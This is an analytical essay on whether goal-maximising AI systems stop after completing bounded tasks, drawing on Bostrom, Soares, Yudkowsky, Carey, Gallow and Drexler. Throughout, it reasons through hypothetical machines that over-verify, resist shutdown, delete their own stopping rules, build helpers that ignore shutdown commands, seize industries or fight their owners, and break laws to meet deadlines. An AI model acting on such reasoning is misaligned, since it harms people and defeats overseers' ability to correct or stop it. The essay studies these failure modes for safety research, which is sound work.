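A machine that can't correct any mistakes therefore has no reason to count. In the interview *AI Could Doom The Human Race Within A Century, Oxford Professor Says*, Miles asked Bostrom about limiting the machine to 100 paperclips a day for ten days. Bostrom replied that it could recount the 1,000 clips afterwards or develop a more accurate counter, perhaps one the size of a planet. But if the clips have to be ready by the end of the tenth day, a counter finished on the eleventh is useless, because it is too late to replace a missing clip.

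Whether the machine can fix an error also depends on what the number refers to. If the goal is for exactly a million clips to exist, the machine can melt down an extra one. If the goal is to have made exactly a million, an extra clip is a permanent failure, so recounting helps only if the machine may have made too few.

### The broom that goes on pouring

The same problem arises with the broomstick that floods the workshop. In *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, a talk at Google, Nate Soares (2017), then executive director of MIRI, imagines Mickey Mouse, the apprentice in the Disney film, writing the broom's program. Mickey specifies a score, and the program predicts the score each available action would lead to and picks an action that does well. Yudkowsky, in *AI Alignment*, defines the score as 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty.

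The score gives no points per bucket, but Soares points out that a broom maximising its expected score would still keep fetching water, because each extra bucket makes it slightly more certain that the cauldron is full. The cauldron might leak, or "full" might mean that the water must stand slightly above the brim.

The broom doesn't have to check anything, because its goal is to put at least a certain amount of water in the cauldron, and extra water doesn't lower its score. If Mickey had asked for exactly forty litres, the broom would have had to stop and measure. A leak that started after the cauldron was full would matter only if the broom had to keep it full, rather than fill it once.

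Soares thinks Mickey also made the mistake of leaving the other things he cares about out of the score. A penalty for water on the floor would stop the flood, since a tiny gain in certainty wouldn't be worth a wet workshop. But it wouldn't necessarily stop the broom, which might seal the cauldron or cover the walls with water gauges instead. Mickey would have to think of a penalty for each of these, or add a general penalty for effort.

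A person would get tired of carrying water. Soares notes that programmers could make a system tire too, but nothing forces them to, and a program can keep searching for better actions without getting bored. In terms of the recount table, tiredness is a penalty that grows with every bucket. People tire without anyone having designed them to, which may be why the broom's behaviour seems so strange to them.

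He also warns that giving the whole system a limited goal doesn't guarantee that its parts will have limited goals. One component might maximise something else, such as how efficiently the system uses memory. That component could keep demanding resources even if the part that fills the cauldron was designed to stop.

### Whether real costs would stop it

Everything a machine does uses some resources, and some critics think this refutes the argument. A commenter on *Superintelligence 12*, a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, argued that matter, energy and time are always limited, and that nobody would pay the electricity bill for a machine that never stopped optimising.

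The cost of continuing to count would stop an ordinary machine, because its owner would see the bill and switch it off. This argument is weaker for Bostrom's machine, because the owner of an all-powerful machine could not act on the bill. The bill would change a maximiser's own choice only if its utility function included money, or if not paying would make success less likely.

Physical risk is a more serious obstacle, because it can stop the machine even if the utility function doesn't mention effort. Suppose the goal is that exactly a million clips exist, and each recount carries a one-in-a-million risk of a fire that would destroy the stock and the factory for good. The fifth recount would have a 0.9-in-a-million chance of preventing a failure and about a one-in-a-million chance of causing one, so the machine stops after four, as it did with the charge.

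Taking over a planet is far riskier than counting paperclips. People might resist and win, or construction might go wrong and bury the warehouse. After four recounts, any plan could raise the chance of success by at most one in a million, so a plan with a larger chance than that of destroying the clips is worse than halting. A machine already powerful enough to meet no real resistance would face less risk, so the argument depends heavily on Bostrom's assumption about its strength.

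The risks a war poses to the machine protect people better under some goals than under others. If the machine only has to have made at least a million clips at some time, nothing can undo its success, not even losing everything in a war. It can ignore the 999,999 cases in a million in which it has already succeeded, because its choice makes no difference there, and consider only the case in which it has failed. In that case, a war might end its chance to fix the error, but so would halting. A quiet recount would still be better than a war as long as it could find something. Once quiet recounts could find nothing more, even a reckless plan with a slight chance of finding the error would be better than stopping.

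An event goal is therefore more dangerous here than a state goal in one respect. Once the event has happened, the machine doesn't need to protect the result, but nothing it does later can undo the event either, so the goal gives it no reason to hold back.

### Doubts that more hardware can't settle

The recount table assumes that each recount finds 90% of the remaining errors, which is unlikely in practice. If two clips have hooked together and the camera counts them as one, it may well do so every time. After a few recounts, most of the remaining errors will be ones that this method can't detect, so another recount would be worth almost nothing, even if it used no resources. The machine would have to try a different method, such as weighing the clips, and then another after that.

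False alarms also limit the value of recounting. Suppose the chance of an error is down to one in a million, and the next counter mistakenly reports a missing clip once in every thousand counts. Such a report is over a thousand times more likely to be wrong than right. Making another clip would almost certainly spoil a correct total, so the machine should ignore the report. A count has no value if the machine would ignore its result. Several independent counters that all reported the same missing clip could still change its decision, so it would have reason to build them if doing so had no drawbacks.

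Bostrom considers a wider target, between 999,000 and 1,001,000 clips, so that errors affecting fewer than about a thousand clips no longer matter. He argues that this still fails, because the probability of having missed the target is never exactly zero. The system might have misread the specification for the whole batch, for example, or there could be no clips at all.

He takes that last possibility seriously. The machine might have a false memory of making the clips, or might have hallucinated the whole thing. It can check for a false memory by going to the warehouse and looking. But if its senses are inventing the clips, they may also invent the recount and the new computers that carry it out. A test that would give the same result whether or not the clips were real can't change the probability that they are.

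More computing power might help if the hallucination contained small inconsistencies that only very careful analysis would reveal. Bostrom suggests something like this when he says the machine could build computers to clarify its thinking. But he gives no reason to expect that adding hardware would keep reducing this kind of doubt, and beyond some size it might not help at all.

In a commentary on the chapter for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, John Danaher admitted that he didn't know what to make of such possibilities. To him, Bostrom seemed to treat the risks as significant no matter how far-fetched the possibilities became. Danaher thought this might or might not be right for a sufficiently advanced machine, and found it hard to say what standard to apply.

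The answer depends on which conclusion the far-fetched doubts have to support. To show that the machine won't halt, Bostrom needs only one available action that is even slightly better than halting. A very capable machine has an enormous number of actions to choose from, and if they have no downside, it would be a strange coincidence if none of them helped at all. But a machine that never halts could spend eternity weighing the same tonne of paperclips and threaten no one. It is much harder to show that the machine will use up the planet, because a planet's worth of hardware would have to reduce the remaining doubts by more than the risk of acquiring it.

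Bostrom writes only that the machine would "quite possibly" always prefer continuing to halting, and he doesn't claim that the problem has no solution. But he warns that it is far easier for people to persuade themselves they have solved it than to solve it.

### Other uses for the resources

People usually stop checking because they have something else to do. Someone who has counted the chairs for a wedding twice could count them again, but the flowers still need arranging. For anyone with several goals, checking again uses time and materials that could have gone toward another goal.

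Having more goals doesn't by itself give a machine a reason to stop checking whether it has met them. Suppose a machine's three goals are to own a genuine designer suit, a genuine designer handbag and a genuine luxury watch. After it buys them, any of the three might still be fake, so it has reason to examine the stitching, trace the serial numbers and replace anything suspicious. None of its goals gives it another use for a spare laboratory, so it still has reason to use the laboratory to keep checking all three items.

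Checking stops being worthwhile when some other goal can always use the resources. Suppose the paperclip counter also gains a little utility from every staple it makes. It will stop counting once a recount is worth less than the staples it could have made in the same time. But then it has no reason to stop making staples, so the planet is no better off. The competing goal has to give the machine a reason to leave resources alone, for example because people are using them. The reading-group post mentions more modest ways to make large investments unattractive, such as goals that take few resources to fulfil or that concern only the near future.

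### Being certain of being certain

*A Little Puzzle about Termination*, a post on the forum LessWrong, starts from the footnote about 32 paperclips and considers letting the machine stop when it is certain enough, by changing its goal to achieving the original goal with some probability *p* below 1. The machine might never be fully certain that it had reached *p*, so it would have to check that, then check its check, and so on. But programmers write programs that terminate all the time, so something must be wrong with the argument.

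The post's answer is that the machine can halt once it is *p* certain, without needing to know that it is *p* certain. A program with the instruction "stop when the probability reaches 0.999" stops when the number reaches 0.999, much as a thermostat switches off a boiler at 20 degrees without first estimating how reliable its reading is.

The answer works for a stopping rule, but a designer might put the threshold into the utility function instead. Suppose the machine scores 1 if its confidence is at least 99.5% and 0 otherwise. At 99% confidence, it now has a reason to recount even if it can't fix anything, because a recount that finds no errors would probably raise its confidence to the threshold. Changing the stored number directly would work just as well. And since the score depends on a number in physical memory, the machine may doubt whether that number is what it seems to be.

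This needn't lead to an endless series of new doubts. In the standard theory, an agent's probabilities are the numbers that guide its choices, and the agent isn't uncertain about them. A real machine's memory could be faulty, but that is an ordinary doubt about hardware, and rereading the memory is another kind of recount. Higher levels of reflection also rely on largely the same evidence. For example, a test showing that the memory works supports both the stored number and the machine's confidence in it. At some level there may be nothing new left to compute, though nobody has proved that the gain from reflecting becomes exactly zero. If the gain stays above zero, a maximiser keeps reflecting when reflection has no downside, but stops after a few steps if there is even a tiny one.

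The stopping rule prevents all this as long as it stays in the program. A machine that can edit its own code, and that evaluates each edit by whether it raises the chance of producing a million paperclips, has a reason to delete the rule.

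## Destroying a planet, and whether the system then stops, guards or repeats

Suppose a machine's only final goal is to destroy Mercury, and that it succeeds and is certain of it. This example is invented. The well-known thought experiments about finished tasks involve things like paperclips and cauldrons. A machine that has made a million paperclips always has some doubt about its count, which gives it a reason to keep working, but it is harder to be wrong about a missing planet. Because the machine is certain it has succeeded, only its exact goal and the design of its program can explain what it does afterwards. Nobody lives on Mercury, so any harm to people comes from how the machine destroys the planet and what it does next.

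The machine could have any of three goals:

- Event goal: utility is 1 if Mercury ever ceases to exist, and 0 otherwise.
- State goal: utility is 1 if Mercury ceases to exist and stays gone for the next 100 centuries, and 0 otherwise.
- Count goal: utility is the number of planets the machine destroys.

Nobody would say "destroy Mercury" and mean "destroy as many planets as possible." But if every training simulation ended when its only planet broke up, training could produce a system that stops, one that guards the result or one that repeats, as with the kitchen robot.

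### Before Mercury is gone

Breaking Mercury up so thoroughly that the pieces never fall back together takes about 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules. The Sun gives off that much energy in roughly 80 minutes, but humanity would need about three billion years to supply it at its present rate of energy use. All three goals therefore give the machine a reason to acquire far more power than people have, perhaps by surrounding the Sun with solar collectors. It might build the collectors out of Mercury itself, destroying the planet as it gathered resources, but enough of them would still shade the Earth.

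The machine also has to survive long enough to finish. *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, sums this up as "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." Like the paperclip maker, the Mercury machine would protect itself and its goal, study whatever physics it needed, and deal with anyone likely to stop it. It would do so regardless of its goals for what happens after Mercury is gone.

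A system whose goal has an end may therefore still stop too late to help people. In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, from the same supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a machine whose goal could be met with a few solar systems' worth of resources would still begin on Earth, and would probably make it uninhabitable. The argument is weaker for small tasks, as it was for easy theorems.

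The goals differ in how urgent they make the task. A machine with the event goal and no deadline would gain by spending a thousand years on tests that raise its chance of success from 98% to 99%, unless the wait adds more than one percentage point of risk. A machine that instead scored a point for every century without Mercury would lose about ten points by waiting that long.

### When every action scores the same

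Once Mercury is certainly gone, the machine with the event goal is indifferent between all its actions, from shutting down to destroying Venus. It has no reason to switch itself off or to stop anyone else from switching it off. It would have resisted a new goal earlier, but now has no reason to refuse one, so whoever reaches the controls first could acquire a machine that can take planets apart.

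*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) discusses a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about agents that can influence whether someone presses their off button. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the agent's preferences are transitive, meaning that if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers X to Z. Such an agent will reliably prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen without a press, and will press the button itself if it prefers what it expects to happen after one. Until the planet breaks up, the Mercury machine prefers to stay on, so it would prevent anyone from pressing the button. Afterwards it has no preference, and the theorem no longer determines what it will do.

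The program still has to select an action, so it uses its tie-breaking rule. If the rule is to take the first action on the list, and that action is firing the weapon, the machine will keep firing at empty space. Choosing at random is not much safer. Suppose the machine randomly picks one of 1,000 equally good actions every second, and one of them is permanent shutdown. On average, it will switch itself off after about 17 minutes. But if another of the 1,000 is to start demolishing Venus, the machine is as likely to do that first as to shut down first.

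Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, found the same gap when he examined utility indifference, a proposal to compensate a machine for being shut down by giving it the reward it would otherwise have expected. He concluded that if the machine stays exactly indifferent, the action it selects will often be undefined.

His examples also show that a tiny incentive can break a tie. In one game, the machine has a 10% chance of running with a sign error in its reward function, and the human's protection is an off button that the machine can avoid. If avoiding the button leaves the machine slightly worse off, the human has a strategy worth 0.9 points on average. If avoiding it leaves the machine slightly better off, for example because it can reuse the button's parts, no strategy gives the human a positive average. The Mercury machine's behaviour would be just as sensitive. If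 its utility function also included a billionth of a point for each year of astronomical observations, it would have a reason to stay on and keep its telescopes running. If it instead included a billionth of a point for saving electricity, it would have a reason to switch off.

An obvious tie-breaking rule is to do whatever a human asks. Carey objects that a machine compensated for shutdown is indifferent whenever shutdown is an option, so it would always defer to the human then, and giving it autonomy would have little purpose. This objection is much weaker for a machine that has finished its task. The Mercury machine isn't indifferent while it works, so the rule wouldn't interfere with the demolition, and afterwards there is no work left to interrupt.

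The rule would apply only to the machine itself, which may have built others. *Human Control* (2023) points out that agents designed around utility indifference do not prepare for a shutdown instruction, and may therefore build helpers that don't obey one. The Mercury machine has a stronger reason to build such helpers, because a helper that people can switch off before the planet is gone is less useful to it. Once the planet is gone, the machine may stop while its helpers continue. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point in *Can we just make it lazy?* For a system that does its job and then stops, they argue, the easiest way to do the job may be to build a harder-working mind.

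Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that a real system would ever run out of goals. A diver wants only enough oxygen, but she has other wants that are harder to satisfy. If a machine has many goals, they argue, just one that it can't completely satisfy would give it a use for all the remaining resources. This is a good reason not to expect exact indifference from a system with a messy collection of goals, but a weaker reason to expect it to take everything, since its goals might also include some regard for the people using those resources. Yudkowsky and Soares think such regard is unlikely to turn out well for people.

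### Keeping Mercury gone

With the state goal, the machine can still fail after it destroys Mercury. People might reassemble the planet from the rubble, or gravity might if the pieces haven't gone far enough. Suppose the chance of reassembly is 1% per century. The probability that Mercury is still gone after 100 centuries is then 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If a guard reduces the chance of reassembly to 0.01% per century, that probability rises to about 99%.

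| Chance of rebuilding per century | Still gone after 100 centuries | Still gone after 1,000 centuries |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% |

A goal that lasts ten times as long needs a guard that fails about a tenth as often to be equally safe. If Mercury has to stay gone forever, no fixed level of protection is enough, because any constant chance of rebuilding eventually makes rebuilding almost certain. The chance has to keep falling. For example, if it is 1% in the first century and the machine halves it every century after that, the total chance that Mercury ever returns is only about 2%. A machine with this goal would have a reason to keep improving its defences for as long as it could.

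The machine may not need to stand guard. If it drops Mercury's rubble into the Sun, there may be nothing left to rebuild the planet from, and a machine certain of this would have no more reason to stand guard than one with the event goal. This depends on what counts as Mercury. If a new planet of the same size in the same orbit would count, the machine would still have to guard against anyone with enough rock to build one.

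The machine could also wait for Mercury to come back and then destroy it again. *Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics* (2012) distinguishes reactive maintenance goals, where an agent acts to restore the goal after a violation, from proactive ones, where it tries to avoid the violation. Its example of a reactive goal is a Mars robot that refuels when its fuel drops below a set level. If the Mercury machine needs one century to destroy a rebuilt planet, Mercury would be missing for about 100 centuries, back for one, and then missing again, so it would be gone about 99% of the time without any guard. A machine that scores a point for each century without Mercury would score almost as well this way as with perfect protection. If a single reappearance counts as failure, the machine has to prevent the rebuilding instead.

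Having to prevent Mercury from being rebuilt gives the machine a reason to stay switched on, or to make sure that something else is on guard. That alone doesn't give it a reason to subdue humanity. Thorstad makes this objection to the work of Turner and colleagues, who suggest without much argument that an agent avoiding shutdown will accumulate resources. In his view, avoiding shutdown would lead to catastrophe if the agent saw disempowering everyone as necessary for it. The Mercury machine could instead hide, or put copies of itself in distant orbits. But it also has to prevent rebuilding, and people are the most likely to attempt that. Watching only the rubble will be enough if people have little interest in Mercury, but may not be if they badly want it back.

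### A car that has to stay red

Yudkowsky and Soares's own example is much gentler: a superintelligence that cares only about painting a particular car red. They expect it to find ways to spend extra energy on making sure the car is red, and on defences so that nobody can ever paint it blue.

A machine that has painted a car red could have three separate reasons to keep working. The first is over-verification, where it keeps checking the colour, but this stops if the machine is certain the car is red. The second is to prevent anyone from repainting the car. This makes sense even if the machine is certain of the current colour, but only if the goal is for the car to stay red, rather than to have been red once. The third is a goal of making as many cars red as possible, in which case the machine would go on to paint others.

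They add that having even one thing to defend until the end of time would give a machine reason to seek the universe's resources, since distant aliens might arrive in millions of years. The car's harmlessness doesn't reduce this danger much, but a time limit might. Suppose the car is on a quiet street, with a 0.1% chance each year that someone repaints it. The machine could remove that risk by seizing the town, but there is a 5% chance that people would destroy the car in the fighting.

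- For ten years of redness, leaving the town alone succeeds with probability 0.99, and seizing it with probability 0.95.
- For a thousand years, leaving the town alone succeeds with probability 0.37, and seizing it still with probability 0.95.

The two plans are equally good if the machine has to keep the car red for about 51 years. If it only had to do so for a weekend, it would do best to leave everyone in peace. A stronger machine would risk less in a fight, so its break-even point would come sooner. A machine that faced no risk at all would seize the town even for a weekend's task, unless its goal included some reason to leave the town alone.

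### The next planet

With the count goal, destroying Mercury adds one to the count, and the machine moves on to another planet. If something might interrupt it, it has a reason to start with the planets that take the least energy to destroy. Destroying Mars takes about three and a half hours of the Sun's total output, Venus about five days, the Earth about a week, and Jupiter well over a century. The machine might destroy the Earth sooner than this order implies, because anyone likely to stop it lives there. It might also build more machines before destroying any planets, as the paperclip maker does with its factories.

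What counts as another planet also affects how the machine treats people who want to rebuild Mercury. If only different planets count, destroying a rebuilt Mercury wouldn't advance the goal, and the machine can ignore the builders unless they use something it needs. If every act of destruction counts, the builders are giving it another planet to destroy, and it may help them finish. It could also rebuild small planets itself and destroy them repeatedly, which might use less energy than taking Jupiter apart. A machine with the state goal would treat the builders as a threat, and one with a completed event goal would have no reason to help or stop them.

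### Going down with the planet

Self-preservation is useful to these machines only while they can still affect the result. Evading interceptors helps a guided missile reach its target, but surviving the impact would serve no purpose. Whether the Mercury machine is like the missile depends on its goal.

Suppose the machine is standing on Mercury with the explosives ready. If it detonates them immediately, the planet breaks up with probability 0.99 and the machine is destroyed too. If it leaves first and detonates them from a distance, the probability drops to 0.98, because someone may cut the signal. A surviving machine could then guard the rubble, which reduces the chance of rebuilding from 1% to 0.01% per century. If it has the count goal, it could instead destroy the rest of the 1,000 planets within its reach, and we assume for simplicity that it would succeed.

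| Goal | Expected utility of detonating from the surface | Expected utility of leaving first |
|---|---|---|
| Event | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| State, for 100 centuries | 0.36 | 0.97 |
| Count | 0.99 | 999.98 |

The machine with the event goal destroys itself along with the planet to gain one percentage point, while the others leave. But if the machine with the state goal could first station an equally good guard in orbit, detonating from the surface would be worth 0.98, slightly more than leaving. It too would then accept destruction, because its goal requires guarding but doesn't require the machine to do it. A machine with the count goal could likewise sacrifice itself if it had a copy elsewhere to carry on the work.

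### Ending the program

None of the three goals specifies when the program should end. That is a separate design choice, and it can change what the machine does even if its goal stays the same.

Suppose someone runs a planner once. It searches for the best plan, prints it and exits, perhaps years before anyone starts work on Mercury. With the state goal, the best plan includes a guard, because nobody will run the planner again if the rubble starts to come together. If people carry out the plan, the guard will work for 10,000 years, even though the planner ran for only a few minutes.

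Many systems that learn by trial and error work in episodes. An episode is a run of actions that ends at a terminal state, after which the system can collect no more reward. If a designer makes Mercury's destruction a terminal state, the machine has no reason to guard the rubble. Even if the designer wanted the planet to stay gone, the state goal has in effect become an event goal. The surrounding program determines what the hardware does next. In training, it usually resets the simulation and starts again with Mercury intact.

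Making shutdown the terminal state has nearly the opposite effect. Suppose the machine earns a point for each century without Mercury, and all reward ends when it switches off. Shutting down after one century would forfeit as many as 99 points, so the machine has a strong reason to stay on even if Mercury could never return. If the designer instead lets the points accumulate while the machine is off, shutting down sacrifices only whatever protection it was providing.

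Training on episodes also leaves it unclear how a system will value what comes after them. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) considers a trained agent in a new situation, where it can either shut down or go on to states it never visited in training. For any set of rewards that fits the training and makes shutdown the best choice, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent could keep returning to gives another set that fits the training equally well but no longer makes shutdown best. If there are n such states, at least n/(n + 1) of the reward sets counted favour avoiding shutdown, which is 90% for nine states.

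The result depends on simplifying assumptions, and counting goals doesn't measure how likely training is to produce them. A true event goal also gives all these states the same value once the event has happened, so swapping their rewards changes nothing. But the developers who ended every simulation when Mercury broke up would have no evidence from training that the system had learned such a goal.

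A third design is a standing loop, in which the program keeps choosing actions until something outside it intervenes. *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals*, by de Boer, Hindriks and colleagues, defines a programming language whose agents drop a goal once they believe they have achieved it. Its example is a shopping agent that has to buy two philosophy books online. Each of the agent's four rules for action, from visiting the shop to paying, requires that it still have the goal of buying a book. After it has bought both, none of the rules applies, so although the agent formally runs forever, its further steps change nothing.

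This agent idles because its rules call for action only when a goal is unachieved. A maximiser in the same kind of loop keeps comparing all its available actions, including harmful ones, and has to choose one even when they tie. If the designers want the machine off, they can put a shutdown command in the program around it. *Shutdown seeking AI* (Goldstein, 2024) proposes another option, which is to build a machine whose only final goal is to be shut down.

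Standing goals can also make the remaining choices safer. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes an autonomous car that can set aside the goal of reaching its destination once it arrives, but never completes its goal of ensuring safety. After arrival, the safety goal still gives the car a reason to stay parked rather than roll into the road, while the destination goal does not. A similar rule against harming inhabited places could stop the Mercury machine from choosing the Earth when its options are otherwise tied. The rule would also have to apply during the demolition, when the machine has the most to gain from breaking it.

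## Fetching milk within ten minutes

Destroying Mercury takes so much energy that the machine would threaten people long before it finished. Most jobs are much smaller. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow imagines a superintelligent system whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Such a system doesn't need to improve its own thinking, invent new technology or stockpile resources. Doing any of this first would be irrational given its goal, because it would delay the milk.

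### Useful to have and worth getting

Gallow argues that Bostrom's list of instrumental goals conflates the claim that resources would be useful to a system if it had them with the claim that it makes sense for the system to acquire them. A billion dollars would help Gallow with his own goals, but he doesn't try to become a billionaire because trying would take too much time and probably fail. Unlike Thorstad's scruples about robbing a bank, this reason applies even to a machine whose only goal is to fetch milk, since every minute it spends acquiring things delays the delivery.

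People have suggested to Gallow that a superintelligence could acquire resources with few downsides. He replies that a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so nobody can say the downsides are small without assuming something about the agent's goals. But we know the milk machine's goal, and the downside for it is the time spent, which may be shorter for a cleverer machine. If walking to the store and back takes 20 minutes, while breaking into a parked car takes one minute and the drive takes eight, the machine steals the car. The ten-minute limit rules out only slow ways of gaining resources, such as spending a week building a flying robot.

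Gallow also has a general result about systems whose goals are unknown. He gives every possible outcome a value at random, independently of the others, and asks which acts would best serve the resulting goals. If there are only two acts, each is equally likely to be better. With three or more, acts that leave less to chance have an advantage. Suppose one act has a certain result and two others each lead to one of two equally likely results. If all the values come from the same bell curve, the certain act is best about 37% of the time, and each of the others about 32%. A gamble's value is the average of two random values, which tends to be closer to the middle than a single value, so each gamble is less often the best.

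He also finds biases towards keeping one's goals and towards choices that leave more options for later. He finds none towards survival, self-improvement, new technology or resources, and concludes that his results support Bostrom's fear of catastrophe only weakly. The results aren't very reassuring either, because with three acts to choose from, the system has at least a 25% chance of choosing each one, however drastic it is.

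Because their values are random, these goals are also unlike any a person would describe. For example, a world with a million paperclips could be worth a great deal, and one with a million and one could be worth nothing. Gallow accepts the randomness for the sake of argument, but says it is fair to think that training a system for a task would make it more likely to want to do that task. When the task is known, as with fetching milk, its details matter more than the theorem.

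### Milk by ten past eight

The milk machine may keep working after it makes a delivery. It might have left the carton at the wrong house or picked up buttermilk, and late milk is better than none, so it has the same reason to keep checking as the machine that made a million paperclips. Because sooner is better, it would try quick remedies first, probably by fetching more cartons. Once those were exhausted, the goal would give it no reason to reject slow ones. If there is any chance that the milk never arrived, even a better detector built thirty years later could reveal the mistake and let the machine deliver milk then.

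An obvious fix is to set a time limit. Suppose the request comes at 8:00, and the utility is 1 if the milk is in the kitchen by 8:10 and 0 otherwise. At 8:11 the machine may still assign a 1% chance to having failed, but it can no longer change the result, so all its remaining actions have the same expected utility. A machine with a deadline therefore becomes indifferent once the deadline passes, regardless of whether it succeeded or how certain it is, while the Mercury machine becomes indifferent only when it is certain of success.

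The machine still needs a safe way to break ties, but that is easier to provide. A timer that cuts the power at 8:15 gives the machine no reason to interfere, because shutting down then can't affect whether it gets the milk in time. A timer set for 8:05 could give it a reason, because it might not have the milk yet.

The machine may also be unsure whether its clock is right. Suppose that at 8:11 it gives a one-in-a-thousand chance that the clock is fast and the deadline hasn't passed, and that this chance falls by a factor of ten each minute. By 8:20 it is one in a trillion. A maximiser would act even on that chance if doing so had no downside, perhaps by fetching another carton. But it would have no reason to start building a planet-sized computer, because the computer would have to be finished and used before the true deadline. A project that takes a year by the machine's clock could help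 only if the clock were so wrong that less than ten minutes had really passed.

This favours limiting the goal by duration rather than by date. Files and calendars can easily give a date that is off by several years, and a machine that suspected this might think it still had years to work. The machine is much less likely to be wrong about whether a year of construction fits into ten minutes. The designer also has to specify ten minutes of real time, because if the goal refers to the time on the kitchen clock, the machine can stop the clock.

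The deadline does nothing to make the machine careful before it arrives, and a tight one can make it reckless. These invented figures give the chance of getting the milk home in time:

| | Ten minutes allowed | One hour allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Drive lawfully | 90% | 99.9% |
| Run red lights | 97% | 99.5% |

The machine runs red lights if it has ten minutes to fetch the milk, but obeys traffic laws if it has an hour, because a crash is then the most likely way to fail. Its score doesn't depend on what happens after the deadline, so starting a fire that won't reach the kitchen until 8:30 doesn't affect it.

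More time makes an easy job safer in this respect, but it also gives the machine time for larger projects. A machine of ordinary strength with ten minutes to fetch milk can do only what is possible in ten minutes, while a fifty-year limit on a harder task restricts it much less.

### Ten million clips every year

There is an argument that a machine would be safe if it had to make exactly ten million paperclips every year. Its task would never end, which might seem to bring back the endless checking, but anything drastic it did to check this year's clips could endanger next year's.

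Suppose the machine's utility is the number of years, out of the next fifty, in which it meets the target. Many recounts have reduced the chance of an undetected mistake to one in a million per year. Seizing the world's computers to count better could then add at most 0.00005 years to its expected total. If there is a 1% chance that people would fight back and destroy the machine, the attempt would reduce that total by half a year, 10,000 times as much as it could gain. A machine that only has to make a million clips once would not face this loss, because later years don't count toward its goal.

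The argument works well against endless checking, but a factory faces larger risks than a miscount. If there is a 2% chance each year that a steel shortage will make the machine miss its target, it can expect to succeed in 49 of the 50 years. If it could end the shortages by seizing the steel industry, again with a 1% chance of being destroyed at once, it would expect 49.5 successful years, so it would seize the industry.

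Next year's target also gives the machine a reason to survive. If its owners plan to close the factory after one more year, the machine can expect one good year by accepting this and five by fighting them. This is true even if it has a 90% chance of losing immediately, because it has a 10% chance of getting all fifty. In the counting example, the machine leaves people alone because it can then expect nearly fifty good years. When people threaten those years, it can expect more by fighting them.

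The owners could instead keep the factory running for fifty years by giving each year's order to a separate system with no interest in later years. Each system would have a reason to resist being switched off in June, but not after midnight on 31 December. It wouldn't be cautious for the sake of next year's output, but its checking would also have to end by midnight.

### Dividing the work into tasks

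The engineer Eric Drexler thinks people can organise most useful AI work in roughly this way. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2018 talk at the effective altruism conference EA Global, he described existing AI systems as performing services with limited time and resources. He developed the idea in a technical report under the name comprehensive AI services (CAIS). LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* contrasts such a service, which also delivers a limited result, with an agent that pursues open-ended goals over an unlimited period.

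Drexler (2025), in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, points out that training adjusts a system to do tasks better and doesn't reward the system's own persistence. Evolution, by contrast, kept only organisms that preserved themselves long enough to reproduce, which is why people expect intelligence to come with a drive to survive. A system trained to win a game has not thereby learned to want to play often, or at all, so training for an event need not produce a count goal.

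In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, his summary of two years of essays, Drexler grants the reasoning about paperclip maximisers, that systems which persistently pursue unbounded goals would favour gathering resources and preserving themselves. But he denies that a highly capable system has to pursue goals this way. If people can get the same work from systems that do an assignment and stop, they can avoid the dangerous behaviour by building those systems instead.

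Drexler argues that even work that seems too big to be an assignment doesn't need a single open-ended goal, because people already do enormous projects without anyone pursuing one. To build a hospital, for example, people would have several AI systems propose designs and others look for faults in them. They would then choose a design, with AI advice. Specialised systems would each carry out one part of the work, within a fixed budget and set permissions, while others checked the results. If the hospital's owners rejected a design, the system that drew it would lose nothing, because its task was only to produce a design. The owners could also change the plan halfway through without resistance, because revising it would already be part of the plan.

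These limits needn't make the systems weak. Drexler wants the scope of a task to be "bounded in authority and resources, not capability", so a very intelligent system could do each part. A contractor that has to finish on time and within budget also does better by using fewer resources, whereas a paperclip maximiser can always use more. He expects that systems with conflicting roles, such as competitors, critics and monitors, will find it hard to cooperate against their owners.

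Using less is only safe if someone counts the right things. A milk-fetching machine told to spend as little as possible could take a carton from a neighbour's fridge, which costs it nothing. A budget won't prevent that, but a limit on what the machine may touch could, if it holds. The limits on authority in Drexler's proposal therefore contribute more to safety than the limits on money.

The proposal also depends on systems treating a bounded task as bounded. As with the kitchen robot, training that ends when the job ends may not show whether a system would have stopped by itself. Drexler lists several ways persistent goals could still arise, including trial-and-error learning, economic pressure, and training on text written by people who want to survive and gain power. He thinks developers can address these risks through training, design and governance because the risks come from particular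 conditions, not from intelligence itself. He also says his structure does not address some kinds of failure.

*Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that still accepts much of the model, says that Drexler's report neglected foundation models, which developers train once and then use for many tasks. On the post's reading, Drexler expected a separate model for each job, trained from scratch with as little computing power as possible. A model that could only fetch milk would be limited by its abilities, but a foundation model can do many other things, so its limits have to come from its instructions, its permissions or what it learned in training.

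*Can we just train AIs to be more passive and docile?*, from Yudkowsky and Soares's online supplement, argues that commercial pressure works against this kind of restraint. It says that some AI systems have been a bit lazy, and the companies retrained them to push harder. Difficult work, such as developing cures, will require still more initiative, and it is hard to train a system to be useful without also training it to persevere.

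Persevering until a task is done is different from continuing afterwards. A system might try forty ways to synthesise a drug and stop as soon as one worked. But the system usually has to judge for itself whether it has finished. If developers penalise it for stopping too early but never for checking too much, they may unintentionally train it to over-verify. Penalising both mistakes would help, but only on work the developers can check themselves.

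### Two strawberries and nothing else

Yudkowsky describes a task with a small result that is very hard to achieve. The system must place two strawberries on a plate, identical down to the level of their cells though not their molecules, and then do nothing else. Nobody knows how to make such strawberries, so the system would probably have to invent powerful new biotechnology. Any deadline long enough for that would also give it time to do a lot of harm.

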